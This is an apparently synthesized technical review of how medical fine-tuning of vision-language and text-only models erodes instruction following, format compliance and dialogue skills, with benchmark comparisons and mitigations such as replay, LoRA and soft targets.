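# Loss of Conversational Ability in Fine-Tuned Multimodal Medical Language Models, and How to Prevent It

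## How a conversational model is turned into a medical image assistant

A vision-language model is a language model joined to an image encoder so that it can respond in text to both images and text. Its main medical uses are drafting radiology reports, answering questions about scans and describing images such as pathology slides. To build a medical version, developers usually start with a general model that already follows instructions and holds a conversation (the original chat model) and train it further on medical images, reports and question-answer pairs.

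This further training, called medical fine-tuning, usually adds medical skill, but it can also damage conversational ability: following instructions, keeping to requested formats, using earlier turns, and answering at a suitable length and in a suitable tone. In *ClinFusion*, Yuan, Qian and colleagues (2026) report this damage in their own training runs and in several openly available medical models. After fine-tuning, the models frequently ignored the requested output format even where their medical knowledge was correct. How this can happen depends on what the model's parts do and what each stage of training requires of them.

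### Image encoder, projector and language model

The usual design has three parts. The image encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, lists of numbers that each describe one patch of the image. The projector converts those vectors into the kind the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors and the user's text as one sequence and writes the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes this design in medical models and notes that the projector may be a single linear layer or a more elaborate adapter.

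LLaVA, a general-purpose model from 2023, has the simplest version. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, connected a ready-made image encoder to Vicuna, an open chat model, by means of one matrix:

$$Z_v = g(X_v), \qquad H_v = W Z_v$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $g$ the encoder, $Z_v$ the image features and $W$ the projector. The result, $H_v$, is a sequence of image tokens with the same dimension as the language model's word vectors. Liu and colleagues chose Vicuna because it followed instructions better than the other public models of the time.

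Yuan and colleagues observe that most medical models leave this architecture largely unchanged, usually with a single image encoder, and get their medical skill from the training data. Their own model instead adds two more encoders for 2D images and one for CT and MRI volumes. The language model still writes every word of the reply, so the conversational ability a user sees depends mostly on its weights.

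### Instruction tuning and preference training

During pretraining, a language model is trained to predict the next token of existing text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that the resulting model therefore completes text and does not follow instructions. Given a question, it may well produce more questions instead of an answer.

A model learns to converse in a second, much smaller round of training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account of this process for text-only general models. The team hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to prompts. The team used about 13,000 training prompts with such answers for instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on instructions and good replies. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for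 each of about 33,000 prompts. The team trained a reward model on these rankings to predict which output a person would prefer, then used its scores to train the language model by reinforcement learning.

Contractors preferred answers from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The tuned models also followed explicit constraints in the prompt more reliably. Their ability to follow instructions generalised well beyond the tuning examples, and sometimes extended to languages that rarely appeared in the tuning data.

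Instruction tuning teaches the model how to respond, and preference training teaches it which of several possible responses is better. Preference training is therefore well suited to teaching qualities that are hard to write down as a rule, such as the right length. Developers now often use direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of training-data detection, lists supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning as the typical components of post-training. Medical fine-tuning, however, often consists only of supervised training.

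### What supervised fine-tuning rewards

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers token by token. Let $v$ be the image, $q$ the prompt together with any earlier turns, and $a_1, \dots, a_T$ the tokens of the reference answer. The probability that the model assigns to the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The loss is the negative logarithm of that product, which turns it into a sum:

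$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid v, q, a_{<t})$$

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower this loss, averaged over the examples. A token that the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token given 0.1 adds about 2.3. The loss is therefore low when the model gives high probability to each exact token of the reference answer, given the reference tokens before it.

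The training loss penalizes correct paraphrases. If the reference reads "no pleural effusion", any probability the model gives to "the pleural spaces are clear" increases the loss. The loss also treats medical content and style alike, counting a diagnosis, a heading and a comma in the same way. LLaVA's training includes the marker that ends an answer, so every example also teaches the model how long its answers should be. Because the loss is computed only on the training set, it does not penalize the model for losing an ability that no training answer uses.

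Developers sometimes deliberately use a model's tendency to pick up the style of its fine-tuning data. *Visual Alignment of Medical Vision-Language Models for Grounded Radiology Report Generation* (2025) first uses supervised fine-tuning on chest X-ray reports so that the model produces well-formed reports before reinforcement learning begins.

### The stages of medical fine-tuning

LLaVA-Med, a Microsoft model from 2023, is old for this field, but it remains a good example because the recipe is short and its developers measured chat ability between the stages. Li, Wong and colleagues (*LLaVA-Med*, 2023) started from LLaVA and proceeded as follows.

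The first stage aligned images with captions. The team took 600,000 figure-caption pairs from PMC-15M, a collection of 15 million image-text pairs from biomedical articles. Every prompt asked for a description of the image, in varying words, and every reference answer was the original caption. The team froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the projector. This stage was meant to bring the features of an image, such as a stained tissue section, close to the words that describe it.

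The team then instruction-tuned the model to follow varied requests about medical images, using conversations based on 60,000 image-text pairs from five kinds of image (chest X-ray, CT, MRI, histology and gross pathology). GPT-4 wrote these conversations from the captions and, in the best version of the data, from sentences in the article that mentioned the figure. It produced several rounds of question and answer as if it could see the image, although it received only text. This stage updated the language model as well as the projector.

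The last stage, task tuning, trained the model separately on three standard sets of questions about medical images: VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA. About half of the answers in VQA-RAD are yes or no, and the rest are single words or short phrases. Nine passes over such data raised the average score on the three sets from 41.2 to 73.9, and further passes did not improve it.

To measure chat ability, Li and colleagues asked each version 193 new questions about 50 unseen images. GPT-4 graded the replies relative to reference answers it had written from the captions. The original LLaVA scored 36.1. The score was 23.3 after caption alignment alone and 50.2 after both stages. Nearly all of the drop after caption alignment came from conversational questions, where the score fell from 39.4 to 22.6. The score on requests for a detailed description barely changed.

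GPT-4 had also written the training dialogues, and a bias toward its own style may have enlarged these differences. A second result, accuracy on the closed questions of VQA-RAD, does not depend on a judge's preferences. LLaVA answered 59.2% of them correctly without any task tuning. Accuracy was 12.5% after one pass of caption alignment and 61.4% after instruction tuning. Random guessing between yes and no would be right about half the time, so the caption-trained model was evidently not choosing between them. Li and colleagues attribute this to the single captioning instruction. Since the language model's weights had stayed frozen, the new projector must have shaped the image tokens so that the model produced something like a caption, whatever the user had asked.

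The chat comparison does not include the task-tuned versions. It leaves open what nine passes over very short answers do to a dialogue.

Later recipes keep the sequence and enlarge it. For *Lingshu*, Xu, Chan and colleagues (2025) assembled about five million medical samples. They also found that early caption training temporarily weakens instruction following, although it allowed higher scores after the later stages. *Hulu-Med* (2025) freezes the language model only during alignment, then trains all components on 4.9 million samples of long captions and open questions, and again during instruction tuning. *InfiMed-Foundation* (2025) puts a round of general instruction following before the medical one. Yuan and colleagues used five stages and trained the language model in three of them. Each stage that updates the language model can improve or damage its conversational ability, depending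 on the answers in the data.

### One X-ray in three training formats

In an invented case, a 67-year-old woman has had a fever and a cough for three days. Her chest X-ray shows a patch of consolidation in the lower right lung and a little fluid beside it. A developer can turn this one image into quite different training examples.

In a training example with a one-word answer, the prompt is "Is there a pleural effusion?" and the reference answer is "Yes", followed by the end marker. This trains the model to recognise fluid and to stop after one word, without saying which side the fluid is on or how much there is. That is correct behaviour when the prompt requires a yes or no, but it becomes a problem if most of the data looks like this and the prompts do not specify a short answer.

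When the training example is a full report, the prompt asks for a report and the reference might read: "Findings: Consolidation in the right lower lobe. Blunting of the right costophrenic angle. Left lung clear. Heart size normal. No pneumothorax. Impression: Right lower lobe pneumonia with a small pleural effusion." The model learns more medicine from this format, including which normal findings to mention. It also learns to use headings, clipped sentences and a fixed order. If every example has the same prompt, the model can lower its loss without using the wording of the request.

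In a multi-turn dialogue, the user might first ask for a plain-language explanation of the picture. The reference answer is a two-sentence description of signs of a lung infection on the right, with some fluid next to it. The user then asks whether it is worse than last week, and the reference answer is that only one image is available, followed by a request for the earlier one. Finally, the user asks for a single line for the handover note, and the reference answer is one line. The right reply changes with each request. "It" in the second question can be understood only from the first answer, and the user's instruction sets the length of the third answer. In the format of Liu and colleagues, all three answers count toward the loss, each conditioned on the turns before it.

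Dialogues also reflect the habits of whoever wrote them. Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to avoid overconfidence, to give no medical advice or diagnosis, and to refer users to a healthcare professional. A model trained on the resulting dialogues will tend to reply the same way, which may suit patients better than radiologists.

### The parts of conversational ability

A model can lose one part of conversational ability and keep the others. The broadest part is instruction following, doing what the prompt asks, including its constraints. A doctor who asks only whether a feeding tube ends in the stomach needs that answer before feeding starts, and a complete chest report may make it hard to find. Reports answer a question too. Yuan and colleagues point out that the referral and the patient's history direct radiologists' attention to certain regions of an image and shape the report.

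Format compliance is narrower and covers only whether an answer has the requested structure, whatever its medical content. Yuan and colleagues explain why this matters in clinical use. Hospital software may need JSON, a structured data format, to move an answer into the electronic health record, and a department may require reports with standard headings. An answer with a correct diagnosis can therefore be unusable if its structure is wrong.

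Using earlier turns matters because clinicians rarely repeat themselves. If the first message says that surgeons removed the right lung a year ago, a white right side on the X-ray is expected, but a model that does not use the message may report a massive effusion. The length and tone of an answer should depend on who is asking. A radiologist with forty studies waiting wants one line, while a patient reading the result at home needs full sentences that cause no more alarm than the finding justifies. Even the tuned models of Ouyang and colleagues sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, so this skill was imperfect before any medical training.

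Asking for missing information may be the easiest conversational skill to overlook, because a model trained only on questions with known answers has no examples of it to learn from. For instance, nobody can tell from a single image whether a nodule has grown, so the safe reply is to request the earlier scan. Correcting a false premise is a related skill. In one sample dialogue that Li and colleagues showed to GPT-4, the user calls a chest X-ray a CT image, and the reply corrects this before answering.

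### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability caused by training on new data. The idea goes back to Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, who in 1989 taught a small neural network to add. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes their experiment. The network first trained on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it got them all right, then on the 17 that involve a two. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

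French attributes the forgetting to old and new knowledge sharing a single set of weights, which also enables such networks to generalise. The order of training matters too. When McCloskey and Cohen mixed old and new material in another experiment, the network learned both.

According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), modern networks still almost completely lack the human ability to learn one thing after another without losing the first. Fine-tuned language models generally lose only some of their earlier abilities, though this is still called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a medical model that ignores a requested format may still write fluent English.

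Some apparent forgetting is also easy to reverse. French describes networks that seemed to have forgotten everything but relearned the old material very quickly, although later work found that this does not always happen. If a medical model has stopped following instructions, a short repair may therefore be enough, or the developer may have to start again from the original chat model.

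## How much conversational ability published medical models have lost

Measuring how much conversational ability a model lost in medical fine-tuning requires scores on the same test from before and after the training. A low score afterward is not enough, because the original chat model may have scored just as badly. Few publications on medical models report both scores. For vision-language models, the best before-and-after evidence covers only format compliance. Most of the evidence on other parts of conversational ability comes from text-only models.

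### Format compliance in vision-language models

Yuan and colleagues built the MedIF-Bench test to track the format failures they had seen after medical fine-tuning. Each of its 900 samples combines a medical task with one rule for the layout of the answer. The samples fall into seven categories: multiple-choice questions, multiple-choice questions with added context, open questions, prognosis, report generation, treatment, and SEER, named after a cancer registry whose patient records supply some of the cases.

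The rules resemble what hospital software or a department might require. In one sample, the model must put its answer on the first line, its confidence (high, medium or low) on the second and a short justification on the third. In another, it must write a radiology report with a section of image details, followed by headings for findings and impression. In a third, it must produce a nested JSON object with its reasoning and several scores for each possible treatment of a liver tumour.

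A program checks each response against a regular expression, a pattern that describes the permitted text. A response that fully matches the pattern scores 1, and any other response scores 0. The test doesn't measure medical accuracy, so a wrong diagnosis in the right structure still scores 1.

Yuan and colleagues tested several general and medical models, and four of the medical ones can be compared with the chat models they were fine-tuned from. The table shows the percentage of responses in the required format before and after medical fine-tuning.

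| Original chat model → medical model | All samples | Samples with images | Text-only samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B → Lingshu-7B | 99.8 → 80.4 | 99.7 → 62.3 | 99.8 → 95.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B → Lingshu-32B | 79.3 → 82.6 | 87.3 → 61.7 | 72.7 → 99.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B → ClinFusion-8B | 98.9 → 98.1 | 99.4 → 97.0 | 98.4 → 99.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B → ClinFusion-32B | 93.3 → 98.9 | 85.1 → 97.5 | 100.0 → 100.0 |

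Lingshu-7B shows a clear loss of 19.4 points, most of it on samples with images. Its score fell from 100 to 35 on report formats and from 99 to 67 on open questions. It did as well as the original model on prognosis and treatment. Xu and colleagues had included general instruction-following data in Lingshu's training, with and without images, but this did not prevent the loss.

Yuan and colleagues count the larger Lingshu model, Lingshu-32B, among those that suffered "substantial degradation", yet its overall score is 3.3 points higher than that of its original chat model. The overall score averages two large changes in opposite directions, so a developer who compared only overall scores would miss the decline with images. With images, compliance fell by 25.6 points, and on report formats it fell from 89 to 31. On text-only samples it rose by 27.1 points, largely because the original chat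 model scored an oddly low 20 in the SEER category, where Lingshu-32B scored 100.

Yuan and colleagues' own model, ClinFusion, lost almost nothing at the smaller size. At the larger size it improved, mainly because its score on report formats rose from 55 to 100. The same team designed the test and trained the model on varied formatting instructions, so the result is good evidence that a medical model can learn to follow such instructions, but weaker evidence about other types of request.

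Other medical models did well without that advantage. Hulu-Med scored 95.1 and 98.4 at its two sizes, and Google's MedGemma-27B scored 91.4. The comparison does not include any of their original chat models, so they may still have lost a few points. But not all medical models fail as badly as Lingshu did on report formats.

Format compliance is also only a small part of conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general commercial model, scored 86.5 on the whole test, close to Lingshu-32B, and only 73.5 on plain multiple-choice formats. Similar overall scores do not show that the two models are equally good at talking to a patient, because MedIF-Bench does not measure tone, appropriate length, use of earlier turns or whether a model asks for missing information.

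### Format failures and knowledge scores

MedGemma-1.5-4B, a small model from the same Google family, has the lowest score on MedIF-Bench, 27.4. It complied on 97% of the open questions but on none of the report, SEER or treatment samples. Yuan and colleagues suggest from this case that good medical data is not enough unless the training also teaches instruction following explicitly. That may well be right, but they did not test the Gemma model that MedGemma-1.5-4B started from, so it is unclear how much of the weakness came from medical training.

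The case better illustrates another of Yuan and colleagues' points, that a format failure distorts other results. In their multiple-choice test, the model must put one capital letter between two tags, and the prompt includes examples of correct and incorrect formatting. A program then extracts the letter and compares it with the right answer. If a model names the right option in a sentence without the tags, the program finds no letter to compare, and the model gets no credit.

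MedGemma-1.5-4B scored 10.3% on the medical questions of MMLU, a standard knowledge test on which random guessing among the four options would score about 25%. On PubMedQA, which asks questions about research abstracts, it scored 6.3%. The previous MedGemma of the same size had scored 66.7% and 72.2% on these tests in earlier evaluations. Yuan and colleagues read the newer model's outputs and found that it consistently failed to use the prescribed formats. This probably explains the low scores, since the model is unlikely to have forgotten nearly all its medicine. They conclude that tests can measure what any such model knows only if it follows instructions.

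A medical model can therefore get a low knowledge score because it lacks the knowledge or because it states what it knows in a form the scoring program cannot read. The share of unreadable answers helps someone comparing two models tell these cases apart.

### Instruction following in text-only medical models

Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) made a broader before-and-after comparison of text-only models in *MeditronFO*. They fine-tuned six chat models on the same set of about 534,000 medical questions with answers, drawn from medical exams, clinical guidelines and invented patient cases. They used only supervised fine-tuning, in which the models learned to reproduce answers written by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

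To check for catastrophic forgetting, the team used IFEval, a general, non-medical test. Its 541 prompts contain constraints that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count or a required keyword. Under the strict scoring used here, a response counts only if it satisfies every constraint in its prompt. IFEval covers more kinds of instruction than MedIF-Bench, but both are limited to what a program can check.

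Four of the six models lost between 17.6 and 31.4 points. The table shows these results and those from HealthBench, a test of medical conversation explained below. Each pair of numbers shows the score or length before and after medical fine-tuning.

| Text-only model | IFEval | HealthBench | Mean length of HealthBench answers, in characters | HealthBench change after length adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
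| Apertus-8B | 70.1 → 38.6 | 26.0 → 42.1 | 1,644 → 5,023 | +6.1 |
| Apertus-70B | 63.4 → 42.9 | 39.4 → 49.3 | 3,250 → 5,061 | +4.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 74.7 → 54.7 | 55.4 → 56.2 | 4,749 → 5,509 | −1.4 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 59.2 → 41.6 | 18.7 → 34.0 | 1,142 → 3,651 | +8.0 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 71.2 → 65.6 | 39.9 → 43.5 | 2,233 → 4,534 | −3.3 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 69.3 → 71.9 | 26.6 → 41.6 | 1,410 → 3,440 | +9.1 |

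Apertus-8B went from satisfying seven prompts in ten to fewer than four in ten. EuroLLM-22B lost far less, and OLMo-2-32B gained slightly, although all six models were trained on the same corpus. Size does not explain the pattern, since the largest model lost 20.5 points. Gemma-3-27B lost 20 points even though its learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was a tenth of that used for Apertus.

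The loss was greater in instruction following than in general knowledge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, both Apertus models fell by about ten points and EuroLLM-9B by 3.6, while the other three stayed level or improved. A developer who tested only general knowledge would have missed Gemma-3-27B's loss in instruction following.

Google's MedGemma-27B also started from Gemma-3-27B, but it kept nearly all of the original's instruction following, scoring 73.4 on IFEval against 74.7. The version made by Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues lost over a quarter of it. MedGemma-27B also did better on four medical multiple-choice tests, averaging 66.0% against that version's 59.3%. A model can evidently gain medical skill without losing that much instruction following. However, Google has not disclosed the training data or the adaptation procedure, so outsiders cannot tell which of its choices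 made the difference.

Some of the loss came from the way the training answers were written. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3.8-27B, write the answers to the medical questions, Apertus-70B scored 49.7 on IFEval instead of 42.9, and Apertus-8B scored 49.5 instead of 38.6, recovering about a third of the loss. They recommend the Qwen version when instruction following matters and the original version when medical test scores matter more.

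The format problem that lowered MedGemma's knowledge scores can also create false gains. EuroLLM-22B's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder general knowledge test, rose by 16.2 points after medical fine-tuning. But the scoring program accepted only answers containing one exact phrase, and it could not read 40.7% of the original model's answers, compared with 2.0% of the fine-tuned model's. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues therefore do not treat the gain as evidence of better general knowledge.

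Similarly, in their medical results, OLMo-2-32B gained 4.9 points on the multiple-choice tests under strict reading of the answers, but only 1.7 points when the program also accepted other clear ways of stating a choice. The method made little difference for Apertus-70B, which gained 5.3 points under the strict reading and 4.9 under the looser one.

### HealthBench scores and longer answers

HealthBench is closer to a medical consultation than IFEval is. It has 5,000 text conversations about health, and the model under test writes an open-ended reply to each. Physicians wrote the grading criteria, and an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) decides whether the reply meets them. Each criterion belongs to an axis, such as accuracy, completeness, communication quality or instruction following, so readers can see which qualities of a reply have changed.

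All six models scored higher on HealthBench after medical fine-tuning, including the four whose IFEval scores had fallen sharply. The totals rose largely because the replies covered more of what the physicians wanted. Completeness rose by 18.8 to 31.6 points on both Apertus models, OLMo-2-32B and EuroLLM-9B, by 10.0 on EuroLLM-22B and by 3.7 on Gemma-3-27B. Accuracy rose by about 4 to 7 points on the four models that gained most in completeness. But communication quality fell on four of the six models, and instruction following fell on two.

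HealthBench also groups its conversations by theme, and some conversational skills improved on this measure. The largest gains, of 20 to 25 points, were on emergency referrals, where the model has to recognise when someone needs urgent care. Context seeking, which means asking for information the user has left out, was also among the themes that improved most. Medical fine-tuning can therefore strengthen some conversational skills while weakening others, and a single score for conversation would not show this.

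Longer answers account for part of the higher scores. All six models wrote more after fine-tuning, and Apertus-8B roughly tripled the length of its replies. A longer reply has more chances to mention something on the physicians' list. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues checked the effect with an adjustment taken from OpenAI's evaluation code. If $S$ is the score and $L$ the length of the answer in characters, the adjusted score is

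$$S_{\text{adj}} = S - 1.47 \times \frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

Answers longer than 2,000 characters lose points, and shorter ones gain them. After fine-tuning, Apertus-8B's answers average 5,023 characters, which lowers its score by 8.9 points, from 42.1 to 33.2. The original model's answers average fewer than 2,000 characters, so its score rises from 26.0 to 27.0. With this adjustment for length, fine-tuning improves the score by about 6 points instead of 16.1.

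Together, the two Apertus models, OLMo-2-32B and EuroLLM-9B keep about half their gain after the adjustment, while EuroLLM-22B and Gemma-3-27B end up worse than before. The adjustment is a convention and does not measure what any particular reader wants. Some questions deserve 5,000 characters, but a model that writes about 800 words by default will often fail a doctor who wanted one line. Medical training does not have to make answers longer, since MedGemma-27B's answers were about 10% shorter than those of the original Gemma.

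The HealthBench results also depend on the judge, Gemma-4-31B. On a separate set of replies graded by physicians, it agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. However, it gives higher scores than OpenAI's judge: it gave gpt-oss-120b 59.9, while OpenAI reported 53.0 at the same reasoning setting. The before-and-after comparisons are still fair because the same judge graded both versions, but the scores cannot be compared with those in other publications.

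Fine-tuned models look better when judges compare their answers directly with those of the original models. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had three LLM judges do this for six fine-tuned models on 516 difficult patient cases written by clinicians. By majority vote, five of the six beat their originals, with win rates between 59.2% and 89.7%, and the sixth was level. Apertus-70B had the highest win rate, although it was one of the models that had lost about 20 points on IFEval. Its preference scores showed almost no correlation with answer length, so length alone is unlikely to explain the result. LLM judges can evidently prefer a model's clinical answers even when the model has become much worse at obeying explicit constraints.

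### A study that found better instruction following

In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) studied text-only medical models from three families and reported that fine-tuning generally improved instruction following. The apparent contradiction with the findings above comes mostly from what they measured and which models they compared.

Their test used ten sets of medical classification and multiple-choice questions. It scored models on three rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's question. The model had to put its reasoning between special tags, give its answer in a fixed format and stop immediately afterwards. These rules are a small sample of what users ask for, and the system prompt also included worked examples for the model to imitate. The table shows how often each model obeyed the rules,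 in percent.

| Text-only model | Training | Reasoning in tags | Valid answer format | Stopped after answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Pretrained | 0.0 | 94.7 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | General chat | 28.9 | 96.7 | 45.9 |
| Llama3-Aloe-Alpha | Medical, from pretrained | 89.0 | 99.6 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pretrained | 1.7 | 99.1 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General chat | 99.3 | 99.8 | 97.4 |
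| Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta | Medical, from pretrained | 0.6 | 100.0 | 97.9 |
| Phi-3.5-Instruct | General chat | 62.0 | 98.4 | 64.1 |
| MediPhi | Medical, from chat model | 39.5 | 98.3 | 83.2 |

For the Llama and Qwen families, Tanwar and colleagues compare the medical model with a pretrained model that had never learned to follow instructions. Almost any training on questions and answers will teach such a model to stop after its answer. The improvement is real, but it does not show how medical training affects a model that could already converse.

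The general chat models in the same families are a more demanding standard. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct put its reasoning in the tags 99.3% of the time, while the medical Qwen model did so 0.6% of the time. The medical model was not built from the chat model, so this gap is not forgetting, but it is just as relevant to someone choosing between the two. In the Llama family, the medical model was much better than the general chat model at using the tags and slightly worse at stopping.

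Only MediPhi started from a chat model, so only its comparison with that original can show the kind of loss that concerns developers who fine-tune chat models. MediPhi's use of the tags fell from 62.0% to 39.5%, while the answer format stayed the same. It seemed to get better at stopping, rising from 64.1% to 83.2%.

A second measurement by Tanwar and colleagues casts doubt on that last improvement. They define a "tuning vector" as the difference between the fine-tuned weights and the starting weights, $T = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$, and test what happens when they subtract it from the fine-tuned model. By this definition the result is simply the starting model:

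$$\theta_{\text{ft}} - T = \theta_{\text{ft}} - (\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}) = \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

MediPhi's starting model, Phi-3.5-Instruct, stopped correctly 86.1% of the time when measured in this way, slightly more often than MediPhi. Its two scores are 22 points apart, so medical fine-tuning either improved its stopping considerably or made it slightly worse, depending on which score is the baseline. The pretrained Llama model's scores differ even more, with a valid answer format in 94.7% of cases in one measurement and 54.7% in the other. Prompt formatting may explain these gaps, since Tanwar and colleagues prompted the reconstructed models as they had prompted the fine-tuned ones. The drop in tag use is the same with either measurement, because both gave Phi-3.5-Instruct a score of 62.0%.

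MediPhi also shows that a fine-tuned model can lose the original chat model's habits even when its weights remain very similar overall. The cosine similarity between MediPhi's weights and those of Phi-3.5-Instruct was 0.9998, where 1 means that the two sets of weights point in exactly the same direction.

### Multi-turn dialogue about images

Discussing an image over several turns is the ability a medical image assistant needs most, and the one with the least evidence. MedIF-Bench includes images, but each sample is a single task with a single formatting rule. IFEval and the questions used by Tanwar and colleagues include no images or multi-turn dialogue. HealthBench grades replies to text-only conversations.

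Researchers have mostly tested medical vision-language models on abilities other than conversation. Xu and colleagues evaluated Lingshu on questions about images, questions about text and radiology report generation. Their training data included exchanges between patients and doctors, but each was a single question and response. The LLaVA-Med team came closer to measuring a loss of conversational ability by comparing their model with the original LLaVA in chat, but they left out the versions trained on very short answers, where that loss would be most likely.

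These studies mainly measured losses in single replies. Format compliance fell by up to 37 points on tasks with images, and general instruction following fell by up to 31 points in text-only models. None of the studies compared a vision-language model with the chat model it was fine-tuned from on a series of questions about an image in which later questions depend on earlier ones.

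## Why medical fine-tuning damages conversation

Published evaluations usually compare a model before and after its whole medical training, so they seldom show which stage caused the damage. Some studies isolate one kind of training, such as further pretraining on clinical text, adding vision to a language model, or fine-tuning on a single image task. Others examine the internals of text-only models to find the mechanism, which determines whether a better prompt or a few training steps can undo the damage.

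### Continued pretraining on clinical notes

Continued pretraining is further next-token training on raw domain text, without instructions. Developers use it to teach a model a field's vocabulary and style. DiMaio, Tuinstra and colleagues (2026) tried it on Llama 2 7B Chat, a text-only chat model, in *A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation*. They wanted a tool to turn a therapist's rough notes into a progress note with four standard sections (subjective, objective, assessment and plan).

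The team trained the model for one pass through 25,164 old progress notes from a children's rehabilitation centre in Ontario. The loss per token fell from 2.5 to 1.4, so the model's typical probability for the correct next token rose from about 8% to 25%. But the model began to ignore instructions and did worse than the original chat model. Its notes were too short, left out important details and often misrepresented what the therapist had written.

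Fine-tuning the model afterwards on the actual task, using pairs of rough and finished notes, did not fully repair it. It still tended to add statements that the rough notes did not support. It often wrote that staff had taken all appropriate COVID-19 precautions, a phrase common in the old notes.

DiMaio and colleagues suspect that the model failed because the notes were too uniform and contained no instructions, and that its small size made the failure worse. They tested neither explanation, and they judged the models by reading their outputs rather than using a benchmark. Still, the failure is consistent with the training objective. Training on bare notes teaches a model to continue notes, so training on thousands of them pushes a chat model back towards the text completion it did before instruction tuning.

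The damage also depended on the original chat model. When the team skipped continued pretraining and fine-tuned Llama 2 directly on the note-writing task, it too became worse at following instructions, for example by leaving out bullet points requested in the prompt. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a newer text-only chat model, still followed requests for particular headings or a particular length after the same kind of fine-tuning.

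### Adding vision to a language model

Joining a language model to an image encoder and training both on images can weaken the model's handling of plain text. Srivastava, Harun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning*, measured this effect in nine small language models. They tested each model on text before and after turning it into a general vision-language model with the LLaVA 1.5 recipe.

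Four of the tests measured language understanding by having the model answer multiple-choice science questions and work out what pronouns in sentences referred to. The generation test, Lambada, required the model to predict a word that depends on a long preceding passage. The table shows how many points each model lost, with gains shown as negative numbers.

| Language model given vision | Loss in understanding | Loss in generation |
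|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.94 | 12.01 |
| Pythia 410M | −1.19 | 8.62 |
| Pythia 1B | −1.63 | 4.95 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.55 | 8.07 |
| Pythia 1.4B, instruction-tuned | −1.20 | −1.01 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.74 | 9.18 |
| Phi-2 3B | 2.60 | 4.39 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | −2.15 | −0.43 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B (instruction-tuned LLaMA 2) | −0.98 | 2.04 |

On average, the models lost 5.3 points in generation and nothing in understanding, so a developer who tests a new vision-language model only with multiple-choice questions could miss the loss. However, predicting one word is very different from holding a conversation, so these figures are weak evidence about dialogue.

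The smallest Pythia model lost the most, but the 2.8B model lost more than the 1B model, so size does not explain the rest of the results. The effect of size looks stronger over a much wider range of sizes. Srivastava and colleagues cite Google's PaLM-E, a vision-language model for robots, which lost 87% of its language generation performance at 12 billion parameters and 3.9% at 562 billion.

They also conclude that instruction tuning beforehand protects a model, probably because text instructions resemble the visual ones that follow. Only one of their two comparisons supports this for generation. The instruction-tuned Pythia 1.4B went from 34 to 35 on Lambada after the visual training, while the plain version lost 8 points. But the instruction-tuned model started lower, so it had less to lose, and the plain one still scored 41 after its loss. In the LLaMA 2 pair, only the instruction-tuned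 model declined.

Another experiment suggests that the loss depends on the type of training data. The team split the LLaVA 1.5 data into four groups and trained Pythia 410M on them in sequence. After the group with dialogues and detailed instructions, the model's language score was 0.6 points below the original. After questions about images, which mostly have very short answers, it was 12.2 points below. The gap then narrowed to 5.0 points after questions about text in images and was 7.7 points after tasks about image regions. The team tried two other orders, and in both the loss was smallest right after the dialogue group. In one of these, the dialogues came third and cut the loss from 11.2 to 6.5 points. Images alone cannot explain this pattern, because every group had them. The dialogue group also included about 41,000 text-only conversations, which may have prevented much of the loss.

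Srivastava and colleagues compared several ways to reduce the loss. One was LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix and trains a small low-rank addition to it. Another was "soft targets", which slightly relaxes what the training loss asks for. Normally the loss is lowest when the model gives the reference token a probability of 1. With soft targets the ideal becomes

$$p(\text{reference token}) = 1-\alpha, \qquad p(\text{each other token}) = \frac{\alpha}{N-1}$$

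where $N$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $\alpha$ was 0.01 in the best version. The model then has less incentive to push every alternative wording towards zero.

Ordinary training on all the visual data at once lowered Pythia 160M's score on the language tests by 7.8 points. LoRA reduced this loss to 1.7 points but halved the score on images. Soft targets reduced it to 2.8 points and doubled the score on images. The ranking changed when Pythia 410M learned the groups of visual data one after another. Soft targets alone then lowered the language score by 10.9 points, compared with 7.7 for ordinary training. Combining soft targets and LoRA with replay gave the best result, a loss of 2.8 points. Replay mixes data that represents earlier abilities into the new training data, in this case only 1% of each earlier visual group.

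### Fine-tuning on a single image task

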